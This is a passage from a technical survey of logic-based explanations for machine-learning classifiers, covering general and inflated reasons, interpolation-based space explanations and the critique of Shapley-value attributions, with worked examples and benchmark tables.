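| 18 up to 40 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 40 or more | no | yes | yes | yes |

For a person aged 42 with a BMI of 28, the answer is "yes". Neither age nor BMI alone guarantees this, because the answer is "no" for someone over 40 with a BMI under 25 and for a child with a BMI of 28. The only sufficient reason is therefore "age 40 or more, and BMI from 27 up to 30", which just repeats the person's two intervals. It covers one of the twelve cells in the table, although five others also contain "yes".

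The decision has two contrastive explanations, {age} and {BMI}. Of the two other age intervals, only "under 18" flips the decision, and of the three other BMI intervals, only "under 25" does. Someone who knows only that a different BMI could change the decision might wrongly expect a BMI of 32 to change it.

### General reasons

*A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (Ji and Darwiche, 2023) solves both problems by allowing a literal to be a set of values, such as "blood type is A or B" or "age at least 18". The complete reason for a decision uses only the instance's own values. The general reason is the weakest condition that guarantees the decision and can be built with "and" and "or" from literals the instance satisfies. The two reasons are the same if all features are binary.

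The literals still need some restriction. Darwiche points out that the weakest condition that guarantees a class is the class formula itself, which would give every instance in the class the same explanation. Requiring the instance to satisfy every literal makes the condition specific to that instance.

To compute the general reason, one takes each of the instance's values x in turn and replaces the class formula Δ with

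Δ and (Δ | x),

where Δ | x is again the formula with x set to true. The formula for "yes" has one part for each row of the table:

The condition is (age under 18 and BMI at least 30) or (age from 18 to under 40 and BMI at least 27) or (age at least 40 and BMI at least 25).

Setting age to "40 or more" leaves "BMI at least 25". Every part already requires this, so the formula stays the same. Setting BMI to "27 up to 30" leaves "age at least 18", which removes the first part. The second part can then apply to everyone aged 18 or over, since people over 40 with a BMI of at least 27 already satisfy the third. The general reason is

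(age at least 18 and BMI at least 27) or (age at least 40 and BMI at least 25).

The general reason is true in five of the six "yes" cells, while the complete reason is true in only one. The sixth cell contains people under 18 with a BMI of 30 or more. Ji and Darwiche prove that the general reason selects the instances that stay in the class when any of their values change to match the instance being explained. A 15-year-old with a BMI of 32 is excluded because lowering the BMI to 28 would change the answer to "no".

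A general sufficient reason is a conjunction of literals that the instance satisfies and that guarantees the decision. It must be impossible to weaken it by removing a feature or by adding values to a literal. It must also be variable-minimal, meaning that no other conjunction with these properties uses only some of its features. The person in the example has two general sufficient reasons:

- age at least 18 and BMI at least 27;
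- age at least 40 and BMI at least 25.

A general necessary reason is an "or" condition that the instance satisfies and whose every violation flips the decision, provided that the features outside the condition stay the same. It must be as strong as possible and also variable-minimal. To find these conditions, one can rewrite the general reason as

(age at least 18) and (BMI at least 25) and (age at least 40 or BMI at least 27).

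The first two conditions are the general necessary reasons. The answer would be "no" if the person were under 18 with the same BMI of 28, or 42 years old with any BMI under 25. The third condition is not variable-minimal, because it uses both features while each of the others uses only one.

General reasons can also reveal differences between classifiers that ordinary explanations miss. Ji and Darwiche describe a patient, Susan, who is at least 55, overweight and has blood type A. Two classifiers classify her as susceptible to a disease. Both have the same sufficient reasons, which are her age and blood type, or her age and weight, and the same contrastive explanations. But their general sufficient reasons differ. For the first classifier, these allow blood types A and B, but only overweight as the weight. For the second, they allow blood types A and O, and either normal weight or overweight.

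Like the complete reason, the general reason takes linear time to compute from an OR-decomposable circuit or a decision graph. Listing the general sufficient and necessary reasons is a separate step that can take much longer.

### Why variable-minimality matters

Darwiche's tutorial has another example, a disease classifier whose answer is "yes" for patients who have diabetes and also meet at least one of these conditions:

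- they are overweight;
- their weight is normal and their blood type is A or B;
- they are underweight and their blood type is A, B or AB.

Lara has diabetes, is overweight and has blood type A. The general reason for her "yes" has three prime implicants:

- diabetes and overweight;
- diabetes and blood type A or B;
- diabetes, underweight or overweight, and blood type A, B or AB.

The third cannot be weakened, but it involves all three features when two are enough. Replacing its sets with Lara's own values gives her whole instance, which is not a sufficient reason. Variable-minimality excludes such cases. Ji and Darwiche prove that, with this requirement, replacing the sets in the general sufficient reasons with the instance's own values gives exactly the ordinary sufficient reasons. An earlier proposal from Darwiche's group, from 2020, lacked the requirement, so it did not have this property.

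Lara's contrastive explanations are {diabetes} and {weight, blood type}. Three of the six ways to change both her weight and her blood type flip the decision: normal weight with type AB, normal weight with type O, and underweight with type O. Her two general necessary reasons identify exactly these three. The first, "overweight, or blood type A, B or AB", is violated by type O with either normal weight or underweight. The second, "underweight or overweight, or blood type A or B", is violated by normal weight with either type AB or type O.

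For necessary reasons, dropping the requirement would do more damage, because violating the condition might not flip the decision at all. Ji and Darwiche construct a classifier with three features that each have the values 1, 2 and 3. The instance being explained has the value 1 for every feature. Nine of the 27 instances are in the other class, and each of them has the value 1 for exactly one feature. Two conditions that follow from the general reason are

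- the second feature is 1, or the third is 1 or 2;
- the first feature is 1, or the third is 1 or 3.

If neither the first nor the second feature is 1, the third must be 1 or 2 and must also be 1 or 3, so it must be 1. At least one of the three features must therefore be 1. This condition is a prime implicate of the general reason, but none of the eight ways to violate it flips the decision, because every instance in the other class has a feature equal to 1. Variable-minimality excludes the condition because other prime implicates use only two of the three features.

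A drawback of the requirement is that it removes the condition "age at least 40 or BMI at least 27" in the age and BMI example, so a 30-year-old with a BMI of 26 satisfies both general necessary reasons even though the answer is "no". For the 42-year-old with a BMI of 28, lowering the age to 30 or the BMI to 26 does not flip the decision alone, but making both changes does. The general necessary reasons therefore do not list every combination of changes that leads to "no". Similarly, an underweight patient with diabetes and blood type AB satisfies the general reason for Lara's decision but neither of her general sufficient reasons. A complete explanation requires the general reason itself.

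General necessary reasons are enough, however, to find the smallest changes. In their later paper on random forests, Ji and Darwiche prove that the violations of the shortest general necessary reasons are exactly the ways to flip the decision by changing as few features as possible. An ordinary contrastive explanation of the same length gives the number of features to change, but finding which new values work still requires testing.

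### Inflated explanations

Computing a general reason this way requires the class formula. In *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023) obtain similar explanations with a solver. They start from an ordinary sufficient reason and add values to each feature's literal as long as the solver can prove that the decision stays the same. The result is an inflated explanation, in which no more values can be added to any literal.

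For the person aged 42 with a BMI of 28, the result depends on which feature the algorithm widens first. If it starts with age, it can add the interval from 18 up to 40 but not "under 18". It can then add only "30 or more" to the BMI literal, which gives "age at least 18 and BMI at least 27". If it starts with BMI, the result is "age at least 40 and BMI at least 25". These are the two general sufficient reasons. When features have finitely many values, the two definitions describe the same explanations, because an ordinary sufficient reason has no unnecessary features and the widening continues until no literal can be weakened further.

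The method also works for numeric features that have not been divided into intervals. In an example from Izza and colleagues, a student's final score is the larger of two numbers:

0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework, and the mark for an optional project.

Every mark is between 0 and 10, and the student gets a B if the final score is at least 7 but less than 9. A student with 5 in the quiz, 10 in the exam, 5 for homework and 8 for the project has a final score of 8. One sufficient reason for the B is "quiz mark 5 and project mark 8". The project mark keeps the score at 8 or above, and the weighted sum is at most 8.5, even with full marks for the exam and homework.

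To widen the quiz literal, the algorithm assumes full marks for the exam and homework. The weighted sum then reaches 9 at a quiz mark of about 6.67. With a step size of 0.2, the algorithm stops at 6.6. The quiz mark can also go down to 0, because the project mark is enough for a B. The project mark can be as low as 7, and the last step below 9 is 8.8. The inflated explanation is "quiz mark from 0 to 6.6 and project mark from 7 to 8.8". It is correct but slightly too narrow, since a project mark of 8.9 would also give a B. A smaller step reduces this gap but needs more solver calls, unless the algorithm uses binary search.

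Tree-based models don't need a step size, because the algorithm can add whole intervals between thresholds. Izza and colleagues tested this on 100-tree random forests for 38 data sets. The table shows averages for some of these data sets.

| Data set | Features | Features in reason | Values or intervals added | Time, sufficient reason (s) | Time, inflated (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| threeOf9 | 9 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
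| ann-thyroid | 21 | 1.7 | 15.8 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| banknote | 4 | 2.2 | 156.6 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| magic | 10 | 6.3 | 831.7 | 0.25 | 6.84 |
| vowel | 13 | 7.7 | 401.5 | 1.28 | 28.05 |
| wpbc | 33 | 19.9 | 211.2 | 0.80 | 144.48 |

The average over all 38 data sets was 7.11 seconds. The features of threeOf9 are binary, so there were no intervals to add. Izza and colleagues attribute the slowest cases to the large number of intervals that the trees create. The difficulty of the solver calls must also vary a great deal, because the magic forest added four times as many intervals as the wpbc forest in a twentieth of the time.

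The duality also holds for inflated explanations. Any instance in a different class must violate every inflated explanation on at least one feature. For the person aged 42, "age under 18" is incompatible with the age literals of both inflated explanations, and "BMI under 25" is incompatible with both BMI literals. Izza and colleagues show how to construct contrastive explanations with explicit values from a complete list of inflated explanations, and how to do the reverse.

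A decision can have many inflated explanations, and the order in which features are widened determines which one the user sees. In 2025, Izza, Ignatiev and others proposed choosing the most general explanation, which covers as much of the feature space as possible, and showed how to find it for tree ensembles. In the age and BMI table, "age at least 18 and BMI at least 27" covers four cells and the alternative covers three, so the first is more general if we count cells. But the choice depends on how coverage is measured, because people are not spread evenly over the feature space. An explanation that covers more of the space may apply to fewer people.

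### Regions of any shape

Inflated explanations restrict each feature separately, so with two numeric features they always describe rectangles. Many decisions depend on a relationship between features. The three-feature classifier from the discussion of distances assigns class 1 when

0 < a < 2 and 4a ≥ b + c.

At a = b = c = 1, widening the range of a first gives "a from 0.5 up to 2, b at most 1 and c at most 1". Widening the range of b first gives "a from 1 up to 2, b at most 3 and c at most 1". Both are correct, but neither shows that a larger a can compensate for a larger b or c.

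In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) drop the restriction to separate features. A space explanation is any formula over the inputs that guarantees the class, so it can describe a region of any shape. They compute space explanations by Craig interpolation, a method from mathematical logic. If two formulas A and B cannot both be true, an interpolant is a formula that follows from A, contradicts B and uses only variables that occur in both.

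Here, A gives the instance's feature values, and B describes the network and requires a class other than the predicted one. A and B contradict each other because the network gives this instance the predicted class. They share only the input features, so the interpolant is a condition on the inputs. The instance satisfies this condition, and the network gives every input that satisfies it the same class. The solver derives the interpolant from its proof of the contradiction, so the method needs one solver call instead of at least one per feature.

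Labbaf and colleagues compared the methods on a network that predicts heart attack risk from 13 features. In the table, a feature counts as relaxed if the explanation no longer fixes it at its original value. The conditions are the equalities and inequalities in the explanation.

| Explanation | Features relaxed | Conditions | Solver calls | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient reason | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 |
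| Sufficient reason widened to intervals | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 |
| Interpolation | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 |

Interpolation was the fastest method and relaxed every feature, but in pairwise comparisons with the interval explanations, neither method's region contained the other's. The comparison may understate what intervals can do. The existing interval program worked only on decision trees, so Labbaf and colleagues wrote their own version for networks and strictly limited how often it could try to widen each interval.

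The main disadvantage is that these explanations are hard to read. Fifty-one inequalities that combine 13 medical measurements are of little use to a patient. Removing all unnecessary conditions reduced one type of interpolant from 51 conditions to 3.8 on average, but increased the time from 0.04 to 16.77 seconds. On two larger networks, for obesity levels and handwritten digits, this step did not finish within the two-hour limit per data set. The problem that Darwiche raised about class formulas also applies here. With no restriction on shape, a formula for the whole class counts as a space explanation, although it gives no information about the particular instance. The definition allows this, but starting from an instance avoids it in practice.

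Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) address the method's difficulties with deep networks in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*. They require some internal neurons to keep the state, active or inactive, that they have for the instance being explained. For other neurons, they only tell the solver which state to try first. Fixing more neurons makes the solver's task easier but can make the region smaller, though the guarantee still holds within it. On handwritten digits and traffic signs, the method was substantially faster than both the 2025 version and VeriX, especially for deep networks, and gave more general explanations. However, the formulas are as complex as before, so users still need separate tools to simplify or visualize them.

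### When intervals change the model

Dividing a numeric feature into intervals is exact if the classifier only compares the feature with a finite list of thresholds, as the age and BMI tree does. Decision graphs and random forests that decide by majority vote also meet this condition. A forest's list contains the thresholds of all its trees and can be long. Darwiche mentions forests with features that have thousands of intervals.

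The choice of intervals affects ordinary sufficient reasons more than general ones. Suppose the tree also contained a test for age 45 that never affected the answer. The interval from 40 upwards would split in two, and the sufficient reason for the 42-year-old would shrink to "age from 40 up to 45, and BMI from 27 up to 30". The general sufficient reasons would stay the same, because a literal can include both halves of the old interval.

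For classifiers that calculate with the numbers themselves, intervals are usually only an approximation. Suppose a linear classifier says "yes" if

age + 2 × BMI ≥ 90.

Two people aged 20 and 38, each with a BMI of 28, are in the same cell of the table but have scores of 76 and 94, so no assignment of one class to each cell can reproduce the classifier's decisions. More intervals would reduce the mismatch, but the sloping boundary would always cut through some cells. An explanation of the interval version might therefore be wrong for the original classifier.

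Developers can avoid this in two ways. They can divide the features into intervals before training, which makes the intervals part of the classifier, so the explanations are exact for the model in use. Or they can use a solver that handles arithmetic and so doesn't need intervals, such as the SMT and mixed-integer solvers used for neural networks.

### One column for each value

Many programs accept only numbers or binary features, so developers often use one-hot encoding, which replaces a feature with one binary column for each of its values. Blood type becomes four columns, A, B, AB and O. Exactly one of them is 1 for any real person, so 12 of the 16 combinations are impossible. With ten features of four values each, only about one combination in a million is possible. Unless a constraint excludes the impossible combinations, the solver's explanations also take them into account.

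Suppose a classifier adds 2 points for blood type A and 1 for type B, subtracts 1 for type AB and 3 for type O, and outputs "yes" if the total is at least zero. It therefore outputs "yes" for types A and B and "no" for types AB and O. The table gives the explanations for a person with type A.

| | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| With the constraint | A is 1; AB and O are both 0 | {A, AB}, {A, O} |
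| Without the constraint | A is 1 and O is 0; AB and O are both 0 | {O}, {A, AB} |

Without the constraint, changing only the O column flips the decision, but the result is a person with both blood types A and O. The sufficient reason "A is 1 and O is 0" is correct but redundant, because no one with type A has type O. Sufficient reasons computed without the constraint are still valid for real people, because they hold for a larger set of instances, but they may no longer be minimal. A contrastive explanation computed without the constraint may describe a change that no one could make.

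With the constraint, "AB and O are both 0" means "blood type is A or B", which is a general literal. The encoding can therefore express some of the extra information that general reasons contain, but it mixes these explanations with ordinary ones. Darwiche prefers to avoid binary encodings and define the logic directly for features with several values. Izza and colleagues kept the encoding in their experiments but treated the columns of each original feature as a group, so the algorithm fixed or freed the whole feature at once.

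The restaurant example in Ignatiev and colleagues' 2019 paper on adversarial examples has a related problem. The paper defines explanations as sets of feature values, but the example also uses negated values, such as "the wait is not over 60 minutes". In the textbook version, the estimated wait has four possible values, so a wait of at most 60 minutes combines three of them. The price category and the number of customers have three values each, so a price below the highest category combines two.

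Rewriting the example to fit the paper's definition makes it longer, but the theorem still holds. "Some customers, and a wait of at most 60 minutes" becomes three explanations, one for each permitted wait. "A weekend, a lower price, and a wait of at most 60 minutes" becomes six. The two explanations thus become nine. The three counterexamples become five because "empty or full" also combines two values. The number of candidates rises from 81 to 240.

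Another solution is to treat each of the four tests as a separate binary feature, which keeps the original lists. This is safe here because no two tests concern the same property of the restaurant. If one test were for a wait over 30 minutes and another for a wait over 60, the solver would also need a constraint to exclude a wait that is over 60 minutes but not over 30.

### Changing to a particular class

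With more than two classes, a person may want a specific new decision instead of just a different one. Darwiche's example is a bank that can approve a large loan, approve a small loan or decline the application. An applicant approved for a small loan would like a large one, but an ordinary contrastive explanation might describe a change that leads to a rejection. Darwiche and Ji's method, described earlier, avoids this by merging "small loan" and "decline" into one class, so that any change that takes the applicant out of the merged class leads to a large loan.

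General necessary reasons make this more useful, because every violation then leads to the target class. Zhang and Darwiche illustrate this with a Bayesian network that distinguishes three types of a disease, numbered 0, 1 and 2. Its features are blood pressure and heart rate, which can each be low, normal or high, and a CT scan, which is positive or negative. A patient with high blood pressure, a positive scan and a normal heart rate receives a diagnosis of type 2. The general necessary reasons for this diagnosis are

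- blood pressure is low or high;
- the scan is positive, or heart rate is normal or high.

The first shows that normal blood pressure would be enough to change the diagnosis, but not what the new diagnosis would be. To find the changes that lead to type 0, Zhang and Darwiche merge types 1 and 2 into "not type 0", which has three general necessary reasons:

- the scan is positive, or heart rate is normal or high;
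- blood pressure is high, or heart rate is normal or high;
- blood pressure is low or high, or the scan is positive.

Each condition involves two features, so no single change leads to type 0. Changing only blood pressure, to normal, violates none of the three conditions, so it must lead to type 1. Changing two features leads to type 0 in four cases: a negative scan with a low heart rate, a negative scan with normal blood pressure, and a low heart rate with either low or normal blood pressure.

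The minimal hitting sets of these targeted explanations are the sufficient reasons for "not type 0" rather than for type 2. In this example, they are the three pairs of features, so the patient's values for any two features are enough to rule out type 0.

Merging classes this way assumes that each instance belongs to only one class. In Ji and Darwiche's circuits for random forests, an instance belongs to every class tied for the most votes. If types 0 and 1 were tied for a patient, the merged class "type 1 or type 2" would include the patient, although type 0 would be an equally valid diagnosis. Ji and Darwiche therefore had to adapt the method for forests.

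## What the guarantees cover and what they leave out

A sufficient reason guarantees the class of every instance in the feature space that shares its values. If it is distance-restricted, the guarantee covers only those instances within the chosen distance. Either way, the guarantee concerns only the model's inputs and outputs. For example, WG guarantees that the admissions classifier admits every applicant with work experience and a good GPA. It does not show whether those applicants would do well at university or whether the data behind the network's probabilities were fair. If the classifier had learned from years of prejudiced decisions, its explanations would accurately describe a prejudiced rule.

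The guarantee also applies to only one version of the model. With a prior of 0.30, the classifier rejects everyone who has no work experience and failed the exam. If the prior is raised to 0.51, it admits such applicants when they have a good GPA and are applying for the first time, so an explanation that cites only the missing work experience and the failed exam would be wrong after the change.

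The guarantee also does not cover causal effects in the world. For example, a rejected first-time applicant might have a good GPA but no work experience and a failed exam. One contrastive explanation is {E}, because the classifier would admit her if she passed the exam and nothing else changed. But to use a new exam result she would have to apply again, so she would no longer be a first-time applicant, and the classifier would reject her with only E and G. If she instead gained work experience, the other contrastive explanation, {W}, would still hold when she reapplied, because W and G are enough without F. Both explanations are correct for the model, but the decision function does not represent how one feature affects another over time.

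### Checking other explanations

Explanations without a guarantee are often wrong about the model itself, even if the model is simple enough to read. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, gives an ordered list of if-then rules for six binary features, here called x1 to x6. The first rule predicts class 1 if x1 and x3 are true, and the second predicts class 0 if x2, x4 and x6 are true. When only x2, x4 and x6 are true, the second rule applies. These three values do not guarantee class 0, even though they look like the explanation, because the first rule applies instead if x1 and x3 are also true. Having x3 false and both x4 and x6 true does guarantee class 0.

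Reading the path through a decision tree has a milder problem, because the path guarantees the class but can include unnecessary tests. In one of Marques-Silva's trees, a path tests all five features when two are enough. He and his co-authors proved that a path can test every feature even when a single one guarantees the class.

For larger models, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, used a solver to check the output of LIME and Anchor. Their example is a small boosted-tree model that classifies animals. For a pit viper, Anchor explained the class "reptile" by four recorded values: no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. A toad in the same data set has all four, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The pit viper is venomous and has a tail, which gives it scores of 0.0290 for "reptile" and −0.0547 for "amphibian".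 The toad is not venomous and has no tail, and its scores are −0.0445 and 0.0079.

In the main experiment, they trained boosted trees on five data sets, with 50 trees of depth three per class, and explained every distinct instance. LIME requires the number of features to be set in advance, so they used the size of a minimal sufficient reason for the same decision. The table counts an explanation as wrong if the solver found an instance that fits it but belongs to another class. The last two columns give average numbers of features.

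| Data set | LIME wrong | Anchor wrong | Size, Anchor | Size, minimal sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 61.3% | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending | 24.0% | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 94.1% | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 71.9% | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German (credit) | 85.3% | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

Anchor did well only on the lending data, where one or two features usually determine the decision. On the German data, its explanations were short largely because they omitted features needed for the guarantee. Some of LIME's correct explanations also contained unnecessary features, in up to 20.6% of all cases on the Compas data. Marques-Silva reports similar results for SHAP when its scores are used to select a set of features.

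Ignatiev and colleagues repair a wrong explanation by running the deletion algorithm first on the features it leaves out, which tends to preserve the features it already contains. For the pit viper, the repaired explanation keeps "no milk" and "no fins" and adds "no feathers", "backbone", "no legs" and "tail".

Supporters of Anchor can fairly reply to the table that an anchor only has to make the class highly likely, so one counterexample does not refute it. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues tested that weaker claim in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*. They trained binarized neural networks on three of the same data sets and computed anchors for 300 inputs from each. Anchor estimated that, on average, over 99% of the instances that fit an explanation had the predicted class. The researchers then used a model counter, a program that counts the satisfying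 assignments of a formula, to estimate the true share.

| Data set | Average gap, all instances | Average gap, nearby instances |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Recidivism | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Adult | 0.34 | 0.20 |

On the adult data, the share was about 65% on average. "Nearby" instances differ from the original in at most half of the features outside the anchor. Even among these instances, the gaps remain large for two data sets.

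Anchor may have calculated correctly despite these gaps, because the model counter gives every combination of values equal weight, whereas Anchor samples from a distribution estimated from data. Anchors might be more reliable for typical people than for the feature space as a whole. The counts are also approximate. The counter guarantees only that they are within a factor of 1.8 of the true values, although errors in practice are about 4%. Still, the experiment shows that a reported precision of 99% can be far too high under a different distribution.

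### The dispute over Shapley values

SHAP's importance scores are based on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The players are the features, and the payoff v(S) for a set S of features is the model's expected output when those features have the instance's values and the others vary at random. A feature's score is the change in expected output when that feature is set to the instance's value, averaged over all possible orders of setting the features one at a time.

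*Explainability is Not a Game* presents a small model for which these scores are misleading. The model predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up.

| Student | Humanities | Arts | Sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Not honours, urban home | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Not honours, non-urban home | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The prediction for an urban honours student in the sciences is 1. Her honours status guarantees this prediction, and changing that status is the only way to change the prediction. But if all twelve combinations are equally likely, her honours status has a score of 0, her urban home 0.083 and her field of study −0.5.

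Her honours status scores zero because its effects on the expected number of activities add up to zero over all the orders in which her features can be learned. With nothing known, the expected number is 17/12, or about 1.42. Learning her honours status first lowers it to 1, but learning it after her field of study raises it from 0.5 to 1. If the 7 and 4 in the table were 3 and 2, her honours status would have the largest score, 0.278, although the predictions for honours students would not change.

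The article calls a feature irrelevant to a decision if it occurs in no sufficient reason. It examines all 65,534 non-constant Boolean functions of four variables. In more than 99% of them, an irrelevant feature could have a non-zero score, and in more than 55% it could score higher, in absolute value, than a relevant one. These are percentages of functions, not of decisions, so they do not show how often a user would see a misleading score.

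One of Marques-Silva's examples shows that an irrelevant feature can have the largest score. The function gives class 1 if x4 is true and exactly two of x1, x2 and x3 are true. When all four are true, the class is 0, and it stays 0 if x4 changes. Yet x4, the irrelevant feature, scores 0.17, while the three relevant features each score −0.12. This happens because the score averages over other instances, and changing x4 changes the class of many of them.

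The best defence of SHAP is that its scores divide up the difference between one prediction and the average prediction, which is a different task from finding values that guarantee a class. *Null importance (2026)* points out that a zero Shapley value does not imply zero contribution, since contributions can cancel, and that the meaning of a zero depends entirely on the choice of the value function v. *Regional Explanations (2026)* describes the same cancellation and treats it as a limitation of local Shapley values.

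The choice of v also matters when features are correlated. Suppose a model ignores a feature that is correlated with one it uses. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values (2025)* explains that the ignored feature can have a non-zero score if v takes the correlation into account, but always scores zero if v treats the features as independent. In the honours student example, all combinations are equally likely, so both versions of v give the same scores and the choice between them cannot explain the result.

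This defence works for users who know what v measures. It does not help users who think a score of zero means the feature had no influence on the decision, which is the interpretation the critics attack.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI (2023)* also answers the objection that the critics' definition of "irrelevant" is arbitrary. The definition comes from 1990s research on logical abduction. Replacing minimal explanations with smallest ones would not help SHAP, since every smallest explanation is also minimal and so contains no irrelevant features.

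The scores can mislead even when a model's output is a number, which answers the possible objection that averaging class labels makes little sense because they are not quantities. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example. The model outputs 1 if its first input is true. Otherwise, it outputs 1.5 if the second input is true and −0.5 if it is false. When both inputs are true, the first has a score of 0 and the second 0.25, although the first alone guarantees the output.

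The critics no longer reject Shapley values altogether. In *The Explanation Game* (2025), Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé argue for keeping them with a different characteristic function v. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes that a feature should score zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

A simple function with this property sets v(S) to 1 if S guarantees the prediction and to 0 otherwise. The student's honours status then scores 1 and her other features score 0. For the university applicant who is positive on all four features, W and G each score 1/3, and F and E each score 1/6. These scores have a clear logical meaning, but computing them exactly can require checking very many feature sets.

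### Impossible combinations and missing values

Impossible combinations can make explanations longer than necessary, as in the blood-type encoding. If every applicant with a good GPA also passes the exam, the sufficient reason FEG shortens to FG, because E follows from G. The contrastive explanation {W, E} also disappears, because losing only those two features would produce an applicant with a good GPA who failed the exam.

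Niku Gorji and Sasha Rubin proved in 2022 that reasons that take constraints into account are never less succinct than reasons that ignore them, and are sometimes more succinct. Jinqiang Yu and co-authors showed in 2023 how to extract constraints from a data set with rule-learning programs, so developers do not have to write them by hand.

Constraints also affect the assessment of heuristic methods. Marques-Silva acknowledges that the checks on Anchor treat every input as possible, and reports that later checks using inferred constraints gave less negative results on average. He still considers such methods unlikely to make AI more trustworthy.

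The disadvantage is that the guarantee now holds only if the constraint does. If a first-time applicant has a good GPA but failed the exam and has no work experience, the classifier rejects her, although FG was supposed to guarantee admission. A rule that holds throughout a data set may have exceptions among future applicants. Using the full feature space is safer if people can submit mistaken or deliberately false data.

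When input values are missing, the classifier may have no single prediction to explain. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* therefore replaces the predicted class with the set of classes that remain possible. Its example is a decision tree for dengue fever with four classes, from "probably not dengue" to "probably dengue". For a patient whose temperature and neutrophil count are unknown, the other four measurements leave two possible classes, "dengue likely" and "dengue probable". If the patient's temperature is 36.3 degrees, only "dengue likely" remains.

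To find the possible classes, the algorithm checks once for each class whether the missing values can be filled in so that the model predicts it. It does not have to try every combination. An explanation is then a minimal set of known values that guarantees the prediction stays within the chosen set of classes. Finding one has no higher computational complexity than it does for a complete instance. This method avoids guessing the missing values, but there is nothing useful to explain if every class is still possible.

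### Shorter explanations with weaker guarantees

A sufficient reason with nine features, the average for the German credit data, is a lot for a person to keep in mind. One way to shorten explanations is to consider only nearby instances. Another is to accept a guarantee that holds for most instances instead of all of them. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* studies sets of features for which

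probability(same class, given the fixed values) ≥ δ,

where δ is a threshold that the user chooses. A threshold of 1 gives the ordinary guarantee.

For the applicant with all four features, fixing only G (a good GPA) leaves eight possible instances, and the classifier admits five of them (62.5%). If all instances are equally likely, G alone is enough at a threshold of 0.6 but not at 0.75. The Bayesian network implies a different distribution, in which people with a good GPA usually have work experience too. Under that distribution, the classifier admits about 79% of those with a good GPA, so G alone is enough at both thresholds. The user therefore has to choose a distribution as well as a threshold, and an unreliable distribution makes the explanation unreliable too.

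These explanations are also harder to compute. Checking whether a set reaches the threshold is at least as hard as deciding whether most assignments satisfy a formula. Finding the smallest such set is even harder, because it requires searching over sets and solving a counting problem for each one.

The deletion algorithm no longer guarantees a minimal result either, because fixing more features can lower the probability of the same decision. For the applicant who has only a good GPA, fixing her lack of work experience leaves eight possible applicants, of whom the classifier rejects seven, or 87.5%. Also fixing her good GPA leaves four, of whom it rejects three, or 75%. With a threshold of 0.8, the larger set of fixed features therefore fails even though the smaller one passes.

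The paper avoids this problem with a different condition, which limits the proportion of all instances that both match the fixed values and belong to another class. Fixing more features can never increase this proportion, so minimal sets can be computed in polynomial time for decision trees and several types of compiled circuit. However, the condition can be too easy to satisfy. Fixing any four binary features leaves one sixteenth of the feature space, or 6.25%, so with a limit of 10%, every set of four binary features would qualify regardless of the classifier.

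### Choosing among correct explanations

The pit viper has two sufficient reasons. They share five features: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins and no legs. The sixth feature is a tail in one reason and venom in the other. Either feature is enough to keep the "reptile" score above the "amphibian" score. The two reasons are equally long, so length does not help to choose between them.

The choice of which sufficient reason to show can matter a great deal. Robin, the applicant from a rich hometown, has five sufficient reasons, and only one leaves out her hometown. If a university showed her only that one, the explanation would be correct, but she would not learn from it that the classifier uses hometowns.

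Combining all the reasons into scores still requires choosing a scoring method. Yu, Ignatiev and Peter Stuckey proposed in 2023 to score each feature by the proportion of sufficient reasons that contain it. For the applicant whose reasons are WG, WFE and FEG, every feature scores 2/3. The corrected Shapley scores are based on the same three reasons but rate W and G twice as highly as F and E, because W and G are sufficient as a pair.

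Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, study such choices by listing properties that an explanation method could have and proving which ones are compatible. They state nine properties, called axioms, and identify five types of counterfactual explanation. Three of these properties would be attractive together:

- the method always returns an explanation;
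- the explanation consists of some of the instance's own values;
- changing all of those values always changes the class, whatever the new values are.

No method can have all three. Amgoud and Cooper's example is a classifier that recommends an outing based on the weather and a friend's favourite activity.

| Weather | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | beach | beach | beach |
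| Mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| Freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

In freezing weather, a friend who likes reading should go to the cinema. The answer stays the same if only the weather changes to mild, if only the activity changes to climbing, or if both change, to mild weather and skiing. So no part of this instance meets the third condition. Ordinary contrastive explanations still exist, because they require only that some change alters the answer.

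A method also cannot always return an explanation that contains only new values and guarantees a different class whatever the other features are. For example, an applicant with W and F but neither E nor G could gain both missing features and still be rejected if she lost W and F. Useful advice to her has to mention a feature she should keep, as the conjunctive counterfactual explanations of Ignatiev and his co-authors do.

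Axioms make the trade-offs clear, but they do not show which explanations people understand. Research on formal explanations mostly measures correctness, length and running time. Marques-Silva equates interpretability with short explanations that contain nothing unnecessary. This assumption is reasonable, but the support cited for it is the limit on how many concepts people can handle at once, not a test with users.

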